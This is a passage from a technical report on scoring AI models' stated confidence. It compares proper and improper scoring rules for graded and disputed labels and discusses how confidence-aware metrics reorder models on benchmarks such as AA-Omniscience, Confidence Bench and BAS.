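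Their study reports only accuracy, but merging categories also affects confidence, because their probabilities are added together. A model that gives 0.50 to "any seven days" and 0.45 to "seven days from Sunday" has a confidence of 0.50 with the fine senses and 0.95 with the merged ones, so how hesitant it looks depends on how the dictionary divides the senses.

Argument classification has a similar problem with fewer categories. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a text argues for a position, against it or, in one of the two datasets, neither. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, scoring 78.0% on UKP, which covers eight controversial topics such as nuclear energy, and 91.9% on Args.me, which collects arguments from debate websites. Pietroń and colleagues point out that the distinctions between support,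 attack and neutrality are often subtle, and that some argument datasets contain off-topic entries or restated conclusions in place of real premises. GPT-5.2 may therefore not be at fault for all of the 22% of UKP texts it was marked wrong on. UKP also gives only a topic, so the researchers had to supply the position that each text was supposed to support or oppose.

### Giving uncertain labels less weight

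A simpler response is to keep the majority label and give divided items less weight. With the weights from the start of the report (1.0 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for nine to one and 0.2 for six to four), the weighted Brier scores are 0.0004 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.060 for C. The gap between A and B shrinks, but A still leads. Comments 3 and 4 now matter less, but the majority label still counts as the right answer to them, so a model still gains by being certain about a divided comment.

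Such weights also need a trustworthy measure of certainty. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that training can favour the better ones. It has over 18,000 pairs of responses, and a reward model has to pick the better one in each. Zhou and colleagues found that majority voting, a common way to estimate how much confidence a label deserves, may not work for evaluating reward models.

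The benchmark's design suggests two possible reasons. GPT-4 had scored the responses on a five-point scale, and the benchmark included only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points, to make the test difficult. Weighting by certainty counteracts this by giving the closest pairs the least influence. The labels were also far from certain. In a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the harmlessness ones. If voters share a bias, they can agree strongly on a wrong label, and the weights then make that error count more.

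### Disagreement as error or bias

One objection to soft labels is that they treat every vote as an informed opinion. If one rater in ten mislabels an obviously toxic comment through carelessness, the comment gets a toxic share of about 0.9, and a model that reasonably answers 1.0 loses points for not matching the error. The raters may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of people who have experienced harassment would call a comment toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. A panel with equal numbers from each group gives a share of 0.60, while a panel in which one person in ten has experienced harassment gives 0.44.

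The second problem is at least as bad for hard labels as for soft ones. In that example, changing the panel moves the soft label by 0.16 but changes the majority label from "toxic" to "not toxic". Carelessness affects soft labels more, because they preserve scattered mistakes that a majority vote would mostly remove.

Experts can adjudicate the disputed items, which works best when there is something to check the answer against. The human auditor and the language model that gave a second opinion had a kappa of 0.81 on the disputed HaluEval answers and their controls, but 0.29 on RewardBench, where the question is which of two responses is better. On JudgeBench, which also compares responses, Jev and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 15 pairs. The final human verdict was indecisive on ten of them, usually because both responses were acceptable. Adjudication can also remove disagreement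 by dropping the disputed items. Philippov and colleagues dropped 56 of their 363 reviewed items, 29 of them because the three lexicographers chose three different senses. They published the individual choices, so others can still score models on them.

Another approach is to model the raters. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of people would choose response A, response B or a tie for each pair. They separately estimate how often each rater reports one verdict when the underlying verdict is another, and how strongly each AI judge favours the response shown first. To isolate this position bias, they show the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge prefers A both times, the preference probably comes from the responses, but if its choice follows the position, it comes from the order.

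In a test on summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, BayesJudge found different patterns for the two groups without data on which raters were experts. Its uncertainty also rose with real human disagreement. But it assumes that a rater's errors follow the same pattern on every item. A rater who consistently holds a minority view can therefore look biased, and correcting for that "bias" would erase the view. Kohli makes a related criticism that older rater models assume a single true label and so discard information about how people disagree.

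Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that if raters must choose between A and B, no model can recover from their votes how many saw a tie. A 60/40 split could mean that everyone had a clear preference, or that half the raters saw no difference and picked a side in the same proportions, leaving real preferences of 30% for A and 20% for B. Offering raters a "tie" or "can't tell" option is a simple way to avoid this.

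The remaining option is to report scores against both targets. In the running example, B has a better Brier score than C against either target, so choosing between them doesn't require settling what the votes mean. The ranking of A and B depends on the target, so the choice between them depends on the use. A platform that wants to apply its majority label should prefer A, and one that wants to predict how divided its users will be should prefer B. On a severity scale, the score must also reflect how far apart the categories are.

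Reporting both scores is fair only if the models are told what to predict, so the evaluator should ask for the two numbers separately and score each against its own target.

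## Scoring predictions on graded scales

On a severity scale from 1 (safe) to 4 (high), rating a level 2 comment as level 3 is a smaller mistake than rating it as level 4. The scores described so far mostly ignore this difference. Suppose the true level is 2. Model X assigns probability 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 3, while model Y assigns 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 4. Both have a log score of 0.51 and a Brier score of 0.32 (summed over the four levels), although Y places its remaining probability twice as far from the true level.

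Whether a score accounts for the distance between classes matters when someone uses it to find a model's worst mistakes. Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, ranked the errors of a model that sorted photographs of the retina into five stages of diabetic eye disease. The prediction with the worst log score placed a healthy eye in the second stage, while the one with the worst distance-based score placed a healthy eye in the fifth.

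### The ranked probability score

Epstein proposed the ranked probability score (RPS) in 1969 for forecasts in ordered categories, such as ranges of temperature. It splits the scale into a series of yes/no questions about whether the outcome is at or below a given level. The probability of each "yes" is the total probability of all the levels up to and including that one.

| Question | Correct answer | X | Y |
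|---|---|---|---|
| Is the severity at most 1? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it at most 2? | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Is it at most 3? | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Sum of squared gaps (RPS)** | | **0.16** | **0.32** |

*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the RPS as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. The RPS is therefore strictly proper, since a model gets the best expected score on each question by reporting the probability it actually assigns, and the probabilities for all the questions together determine the whole distribution. Many researchers divide the sum by the number of questions, which would give 0.053 for X and 0.107 for Y.

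The RPS treats the steps of the scale as equal. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) raises this objection to Epstein's original formula. On a moderation scale, the step from medium to high severity may matter far more than the step from safe to low. An evaluator can allow for this by giving some questions more weight, and the score stays proper as long as every weight is positive. If the last question counts three times, X still scores 0.16 but Y scores 0.64.

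Galdran raises a different objection, that the RPS favours symmetric predictions. On a three-level scale where the middle level is correct, probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 get an RPS of 0.09 (after dividing by two). Probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 get a worse score, 0.1025, even though they give the correct level more probability. Galdran's alternative, the squared absolute RPS, adds up the absolute gaps before squaring, which gives the second prediction the better score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) presents this score as a solution.

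But the new score is not proper, although Galdran groups it with the proper scoring rules. Suppose a model's probabilities for the three levels are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under those probabilities, its expected squared absolute RPS is 0.232 if it reports them, but a better (lower) 0.200 if it reports a probability of 1 for the middle level. The ordinary RPS is therefore the safer choice for comparing models' probabilities, even though it favors symmetric predictions.

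### Wasserstein and Manhattan distances

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. To put all of X's probability on level 2, 0.4 has to move one level, for a distance of 0.4. For Y, the same amount has to move two levels, for a distance of 0.8. On a scale with equal steps, the distance is the sum of the absolute gaps in the table above, whereas the RPS adds up their squares.

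The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions in each category. It is 0.8 for both X and Y because it ignores the order of the categories. It is twice the total variation distance, which Baan and colleagues used to compare models with raters' votes.

Neither distance is proper, because both reward exaggeration just as the plain distance does with yes/no labels. If X's probabilities are what it believes, it would get a better expected score by putting all its probability on level 2. As with the total variation distance, scoring against a few raters' votes instead of a single true level doesn't fix this.

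*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem in training. When a model learns from samples, minimizing the Wasserstein distance can push it in the wrong direction on average. The Cramér distance, which squares the gaps between cumulative probabilities as the RPS does, avoids this bias. When each item has only a few raters, it is therefore better to compare the model's cumulative probabilities with the raters' by squared gaps than by the Wasserstein distance.

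### The Learning with Disagreements shared task

Competition organisers have nevertheless moved towards these distances. In the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, teams build systems that predict how raters will split. The 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, had only yes/no labels, and its main metric was cross-entropy, the log score averaged over the raters' votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which added two datasets with graded ratings and dropped cross-entropy.

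The organisers cite earlier work by Rizzi and colleagues, who found that cross-entropy behaved counterintuitively and that the Manhattan distance suited yes/no labels better. For the graded scales, the organisers chose the Wasserstein distance because it penalises a prediction in proportion to how far off it is. Both distances are 0 for a perfect prediction, whereas the best possible cross-entropy depends on how the raters split, and is 0.67 for a 60/40 split. The distances are therefore easier to read but, unlike cross-entropy, they are not proper scoring rules.

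The table shows the distances (lower is better) for the three highest-ranked systems and for a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data.

| Dataset | Labels | Items | Distance | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Irony | yes/no | 18,778 | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
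| Paraphrases | −5 to 5 | 500 | Wasserstein | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference | three categories | 500 | Manhattan | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, which came first and second overall, gave large language models examples of each rater's earlier answers. The third system, twinhter, used BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, and had the lowest distance on the two small datasets. Its lead on paraphrases was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 50 test items. On irony, the team PromotionGo tied for first place using a smaller model trained to minimize the Manhattan distance itself.

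Wasserstein distances are hard to compare across datasets because the maximum depends on the length of the scale. Opt-ICL does much worse on paraphrases than on sarcasm by raw distance, but better as a share of the maximum (12% of 10 on paraphrases, 15% of 5 on sarcasm).

The top systems' soft labels do not express a model's confidence in the usual sense. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o ten of a rater's past answers, asked it to predict that rater's next one, and counted the predictions for all of an item's raters to get its soft label. The system copied individual habits well, such as one rater's fondness for the score 0. But the models they tried often predicted unanimity on seemingly straightforward items that had divided raters.

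### Probability-weighted scores

A grader often needs one number instead of a distribution. The probability-weighted score is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability, which is 2.4 for X and 2.8 for Y. If a model's probabilities are accurate, this average has the lowest expected squared error of any single number, so it is a sensible forecast of a numerical rating.

It also hides how the probability is spread. The table compares three forecasts when the true level is 2.

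| Forecast | Probability-weighted score | RPS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 2, half on 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half on 1, half on 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Half on 1, half on 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The first two forecasts have the same average, but a moderator would want to look at the second comment much sooner, since it might be harmless or among the worst on the platform. The third forecast's average equals the true level, but the forecast gives that level no probability.

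The probabilities can come from the model's output tokens, from percentages it states or from repeated samples. Thelwall and Yang (2025) used ChatGPT to score the quality of journal articles. They tested the first two methods because averaging several of its scores was already known to bring them closer to human judgements. Token probabilities are less suitable when a model reasons before it gives a score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, point out that the score then depends on the particular reasoning the model wrote, so they sample several chains of reasoning instead.

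The Bridge method also deals with unequal steps between rating levels. It places each response on a continuous scale and uses human ratings to estimate where one level ends and the next begins. In tests with six language models as judges on two benchmarks, Bridge brought the predicted ratings closer to the human ones and improved calibration.

### Evidence from automatic grading

Weighted scores have helped somewhat in grading creativity. *Know When to Trust* used over 20,000 answers to the Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object. Replacing the model's top score with the weighted one raised the correlation with human judges from 0.781 to 0.812, according to *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026) in The Creativity Byte, a newsletter by one of the researchers. *Know When to Trust*, which also combined different models, reports an increase to 0.823.

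The Creativity Byte gives the example of using a paperclip to remove grout, which human experts scored 2.5 out of 5. The model's two most likely scores were 2.2 and 2.6, with equal probability, and the weighted average over all its candidates was 2.5. The tool measures confidence as the probability of the most likely score, which can understate confidence. Two equally likely scores can each have a probability of at most 0.5, so the measure is low even if nearly all the probability lies between 2.2 and 2.6. On a fine scale, the spread of the distribution is a better guide to confidence.

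*The Creativity Byte* reports that leaving out low-confidence answers improved accuracy for every model tested. *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models* (2026) found a similar benefit for drawings in six science tasks. But confidence is more useful for some models than for others. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models stated lower confidence when human graders had disagreed. Claude Haiku's average fell from 0.909 to 0.833, but Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, so a teacher would struggle to find a useful cut-off for Gemini Lite.

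Whether near misses count can greatly change a model's score on a graded scale. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to place 27,683 French exam essays on the six-level European scale of language ability. The models typically matched the reference level on about 57% of essays and came within one level on 98%. They look mediocre by the first measure and almost perfect by the second, so Wilkens and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure.

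The choice of measure can also change whether the model or a human rater scores higher. On the 791 essays whose two human raters were two levels apart, a rater matched the reference 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the basic model. But the model was within one level of the reference on 92% of these essays, compared with 57% for a rater. The raters' lower figure is partly an artefact, because the reference usually matched one of the two raters, which put the other rater two levels off.

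A separate set of 961 essays, each with at least nine raters, gives a fairer comparison. The best single model matched the reference on 67% of these essays, while two randomly chosen raters matched it on 59% and 65%. When Wilkens and colleagues combined ten copies of each model by majority vote, the most accurate of the four designs had an ECE of 0.15, and the other three each had 0.08. ECE ignores how far off a prediction is, so an essay placed one level too high counts as just as wrong as one placed four levels too high.

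*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 measures of uncertainty to find which best predicts grading errors. In the study, 14 language models graded answers to 14 questions on scales from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, grading each answer five times. Four of the measures used only how often each grade appeared, and the others compared the wording of the model's explanations. The entropy of the five grades predicted errors best on average. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest grader, comparing the explanations worked better on the two public datasets.

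Entropy ignores the distance between grades. Grades of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same entropy as 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, although the second set should worry a teacher more. This may be why entropy's lead over the best explanation-based measure shrank when the size of errors counted. Entropy's average rank was 2.26 places better by AUROC (here the chance that a wrong grade has higher uncertainty than a right one) and 1.25 places better by the C-index, which checks whether larger errors have higher uncertainty.

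Li, Filippov and colleagues did not include an obvious alternative, the standard deviation of the five grades. They argue that arithmetic on grades is invalid because the distances between grades aren't comparable. In one of their datasets, 3 means correct, 2 partly correct, 1 contradictory and 0 irrelevant, and it is hard to say whether a contradiction is one step better than an irrelevant answer. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to one of their four evaluation metrics, which averages the absolute differences between grades.

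### Reading a degree as a probability

Graded scores are often rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes them easy to mistake for probabilities. If level 1 on a four-level severity scale becomes 0 and level 4 becomes 1, a comment at level 2 gets 0.33. Suppose a model correctly gives 0.33 to each of a hundred mild insults that every rater calls toxic. An evaluator who reads 0.33 as a 33% chance of "toxic" would record an accuracy of 0, an ECE of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.44, although the model judged the severity of every comment correctly.

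The same confusion can affect which comments a platform removes. On the new scale, X's probability-weighted score of 2.4 becomes 0.47 and Y's 2.8 becomes 0.60. If a platform wants to remove comments at level 3 or above and treats these scores as the probability that a comment qualifies, a threshold of 0.5 would lead it to remove Y's comment and keep X's, even though both models gave a 40% chance of level 3 or above. The rescaled score is the average of the probabilities of reaching levels 2, 3 and 4, so it usually differs from the probability of reaching any one of them.

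Partial credit in exams raises the same issue, because half marks for a proof do not mean a 50% chance that it is correct. The grading system in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) sends every answer with an AI score below a chosen threshold to a human grader, then uses a separate risk check to decide whether to accept the remaining scores. A moderation platform could also separate severity from probability by setting a severity level for removal and asking the model for the probability that a comment reaches it.

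## How rankings change on questions with one correct answer

A confidence-based score may rank models differently from accuracy, depending on the models and the questions. Four recent evaluations give evidence for questions with settled answers, such as exam questions and facts from reference works. On these questions, a wrong answer is the model's mistake rather than a difference of opinion. The results alone therefore don't show whether rankings change on borderline items, where the label may be as doubtful as the model's answer.

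### Several marking schemes on the same questions

*Check The Scoreboard* tested its 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers 57 university subjects, and SuperGPQA covers 285 subjects at graduate level. The models answered under ordinary marking and several alternatives, including negative marking, confidence-based marking with three levels, and a full probability distribution over the options. As a control, the researchers reworded the ordinary prompt without changing the marking.

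The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and the ranking by accuracy. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship. The first four ARC figures are as published, and the rest are approximate recalculations from the published ranks.

| Marking | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
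| Negative marking | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Full distribution | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Full distribution, without GLM-4.6 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

On ARC, confidence-based marking changed the order of the models slightly less than rewording the prompt did, mainly because the models gave high confidence levels on most of the questions. If every model always chose the highest level, the marks would rank them in the same order as accuracy. On the much harder SuperGPQA, the models used the lower levels more often, and confidence-based marking changed the order more than rewording did, though still not by much.

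ARC ranks are also fragile because the questions are too easy for most of these models. Nineteen of the 31 have an accuracy between 96.0% and 98.1%. Rewording the prompt moved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from joint 10th to joint 19th, although it answered only eight fewer questions correctly. All the results come from a single run, so some of these rank changes are probably due to chance.

### Why GLM-4.6 fell 16 places

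Asking for a full distribution seems to reorder the models more, but on ARC much of the effect comes from one of them. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranks 14th by accuracy and 30th by its distributions. Rank correlation squares each model's change of rank, so this fall accounts for 37% of the total disagreement between the two rankings. Without GLM-4.6, the correlation on ARC rises from 0.86 to about 0.91, close to the 0.93 for rewording. (The 0.91 is an approximate calculation from the published ranks and does not appear in the paper.)

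GLM-4.6's fall is probably due to badly formatted replies. The scores in *Check The Scoreboard* appear to be 1 minus half the Brier score summed over the options, which gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0.625 for an even split between four options. GLM-4.6 scored only 0.483 on ARC, although it chose the right answer to 96.6% of the questions under ordinary marking. If all its replies were readable, it must have put most of its probability on wrong options for many questions that it could answer. A simpler explanation is that the scoring software couldn't read about half of its replies and gave them 0, since 0.483 is half of 0.966. The paper doesn't explain how it scored unreadable replies.

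Llama 3.1 70B is a clearer case. It answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly under ordinary marking but scored exactly 0 when asked for distributions. If its replies had been readable, a score of 0 would have required complete certainty in a wrong option on all 1,000 questions. Llama's failure affected the correlation less than GLM-4.6's because Llama already ranked 27th and could fall only to 31st.

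GLM-4.6 ranked 7th on ARC under confidence-based marking, where it had no trouble with the answer format. Its poor distribution score may simply reflect a failure to produce a list of numbers in the required form, rather than very poor judgment of its own knowledge.

### A weak model that rose 19 places

A formatting failure by GLM-4.6 can't explain the reordering on SuperGPQA, because leaving that model out doesn't change the correlation. Command R7B, a small model from the Canadian company Cohere, changes rank the most there, rising from last by accuracy, with 15.3% of its answers right, to 12th by its distributions, with a score of 0.529.

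With ten options, the usual number in SuperGPQA, splitting probability evenly scores 0.55. Command R7B therefore probably spread its probability widely, while more knowledgeable models lost points by being confident in wrong answers. A model that gave an even split on every question would have come 10th. A proper score is supposed to work this way, but such a model would be useless to someone who needs answers to graduate-level questions. The score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

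Command R7B's apparently low confidence also depended on the format. It came last on SuperGPQA under confidence-based marking, and its score suggests it reported the highest confidence level nearly every time. Leaving it out raises the correlation for distributions to about 0.88, still well below the 0.99 for rewording. Full distributions therefore do seem to change rankings on hard questions, where the models make many mistakes and can differ in how confidently they make them.

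The scheme that best matched users' preferences lets a model keep answering until it gets the question right, and gives fewer points for each further attempt. It does not require the model to state its confidence. In a comparison on ARC with some of the models, its ranking correlated at 0.86 with the ranking on LLM Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies, compared with 0.79 for accuracy.

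### Abstention in AA-Omniscience

When a model may decline to answer, its choice gives a coarse signal of its confidence, showing only whether it was sure enough to try. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around this signal for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The models cannot use search and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

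A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and partial answers and abstentions earn 0, so the break-even confidence is 50%. The average, multiplied by 100, is called the Omniscience Index, or the net score in the current version.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is H(1 − A), so

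index = 100 × (A − H(1 − A)).

The table shows why the most accurate models did not rank first when the benchmark came out in November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, except Claude 4.1 Opus's index, which is the published figure.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
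| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of all 36 models because it abstained more often when it didn't know the answer. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes the lower ranks of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to their tendency to guess. Only three models scored above 0, so a model that answered no questions would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say models rarely abstain that much in practice, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

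The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that answers every question, 90% of them correctly and the rest wrongly, has a hallucination rate of 100%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones.

### The current version of AA-Omniscience

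Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected or clarified others, added new ones and changed the model that grades the answers. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

The most accurate model now also has the highest net score. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The same model at lower settings takes second and third place on both lists. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, is therefore roughly 57%.

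Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model that presumably leaves most of the questions unanswered, so its low rate is less impressive than the same rate would be in a model that knows a lot.

A more accurate model has fewer questions on which caution can raise its score. A model that is right on 79% of the questions would have a net score of 58 even if it guessed wrongly on all the others. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would need about 68% accuracy to match Fable 5.2's net score of 67. Differences in caution affected the rankings much more in November 2025, when the best accuracy was 39%.

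On the original version, accuracy and the index could still give different results in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had set a record for accuracy, with 67.2% against Fable 5's 65.4%. But Fable 5.1 attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from Fable 5's 63.6%. The formula gives both models an index of 43.4, so Fable 5.1 did not improve on Fable 5 by this measure.

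A model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can fall when the model replaces an abstention with a right answer. The index combines nine evaluations, and it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 90, which is close to Fable 5.2's record. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, its accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points. But its hallucination rate rises by about 0.27 points, because the same 120 errors are now divided by 209 questions instead of 210, so the combined score falls slightly. Another right answer always raises the net score, which the index does not use.

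### Confidence Bench

Abstention can't distinguish an answer given with 60% confidence from one given with 99%. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures that difference by asking 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it is correct. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions are divided equally between spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

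Each model's score is the Brier score for its confidence in the answer it chose. The table compares this with the score the model would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
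| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. They give that title to Claude Opus 4.6, which comes first only before rounding. The gap in their Brier scores is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it can't support a ranking.

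Other data support the conclusion better. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini's score with fewer right answers, so its confidence must have compensated more for its errors. Claude beat its own constant-confidence score by 0.079, while Gemini beat its own by only 0.040. Claude also had a lower ECE, 0.069 compared with 0.086. But GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067, so Claude isn't clearly the best calibrated of the 15 on that measure either.

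The comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more convincing. Their accuracies are almost equal, but their Brier scores differ by 0.068, several times the variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than a constant value, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was much more useful.

The rankings of all 15 models by accuracy and by Brier score have a correlation of about 0.91, so most changes are small. For example, Sonnet 4.6 rises from 11th to 8th, and Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 6th to 9th.

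Five of the models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was right on 67% of the questions and scored 0.191. This form of the Brier score gives no separate credit for being right, so a worse score doesn't mean that a model is less useful than guessing.

The treatment of refusals also affects the ranking. When a model gave no readable answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with 25% confidence. This happened in 112 of GPT-5 Nano's 600 replies. Across all the models, most refusals were on questions about particular words in books, and most of those were over copyright. A copyright refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the word, but the benchmark scores it as an honest admission of ignorance. This raises the score of a model that would otherwise have given a confident wrong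 answer and lowers the score of one that knew the word.

The "unknowable" questions may be badly named. Models usually stated 25% confidence on them but were right far more than 25% of the time. Some wrong options were perhaps easier to rule out than the researchers intended, in which case the models were guessing better than chance and their stated confidence was too low.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

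AA-Omniscience applies one penalty for wrong answers, and another penalty might rank the models differently. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over a range of penalties instead of choosing one. The points at each threshold are the same as in the tests with announced penalties, but the model states a confidence s instead of deciding when to abstain. The evaluator counts its answer at every threshold up to s and treats it as an abstention at higher thresholds.

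The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. A right answer with confidence s earns 1 point at each threshold up to s, so it scores s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at each threshold t up to s, so it scores s + ln(1 − s), which is −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5 and −3.62 at 0.99.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when the stated confidence s equals p. BAS is therefore proper, as Tan and colleagues' result on combining thresholds implies. In the running example, A scores 0.98, B 0.62 and C 0.20, the same order as on the Brier and log scores.

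BAS differs from the log score mainly in how it treats underconfidence. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0 has an infinite log loss but a BAS of 0, the same as abstaining. But the two scores gave similar results for the models Wu and colleagues tested, because overconfident errors dominated both.

The study collected answers and stated confidence from 12 models on three benchmarks. The models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, all well behind the current frontier. The figures in the last column are approximate, calculated from the published scores.

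| Benchmark | Accuracy | BAS | Rank correlation of BAS with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 75% to 92% | 0.39 to 0.76 | 0.90 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5% to 85% | −6.52 to 0.57 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 9% to 33% | −3.86 to −0.48 | 0.53 |

The order changes most on SimpleQA, where every model was wrong on at least two-thirds of the questions. Grok-3 was the most accurate but ranked fifth by BAS. GPT-oss-120B rose from ninth to third, despite answering only 12% of the questions correctly. All 12 models had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by stating a confidence of 0 every time.

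BAS also separates models with similar accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had accuracies of 19.4% and 20.2% and ECEs of 68.1 and 68.8 percentage points, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1, which lowers BAS sharply but adds little to ECE.

Because of this sensitivity, BAS needs a cap on confidence, as the log score does. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, sets the cap at 0.9999, as Wu and colleagues did, which limits the loss on one answer to 8.21. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had a BAS of −6.52 on AIME with 15% of its answers right. With full confidence on every problem, it would have scored about −6.8, or about −2.9 if the cap were 0.99. The size of such a score therefore depends mostly on the cap, though either cap would show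 that Phi-4 was badly overconfident.

In some comparisons, the way models were asked for their confidence affected scores more than the choice of model did. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer with one confidence level, Llama's BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, while its accuracy hardly changed. All five models in this test improved, but by different amounts. Grok-3 Mini rose from −0.86 to −0.50, which moved it from well ahead of Llama to behind it.

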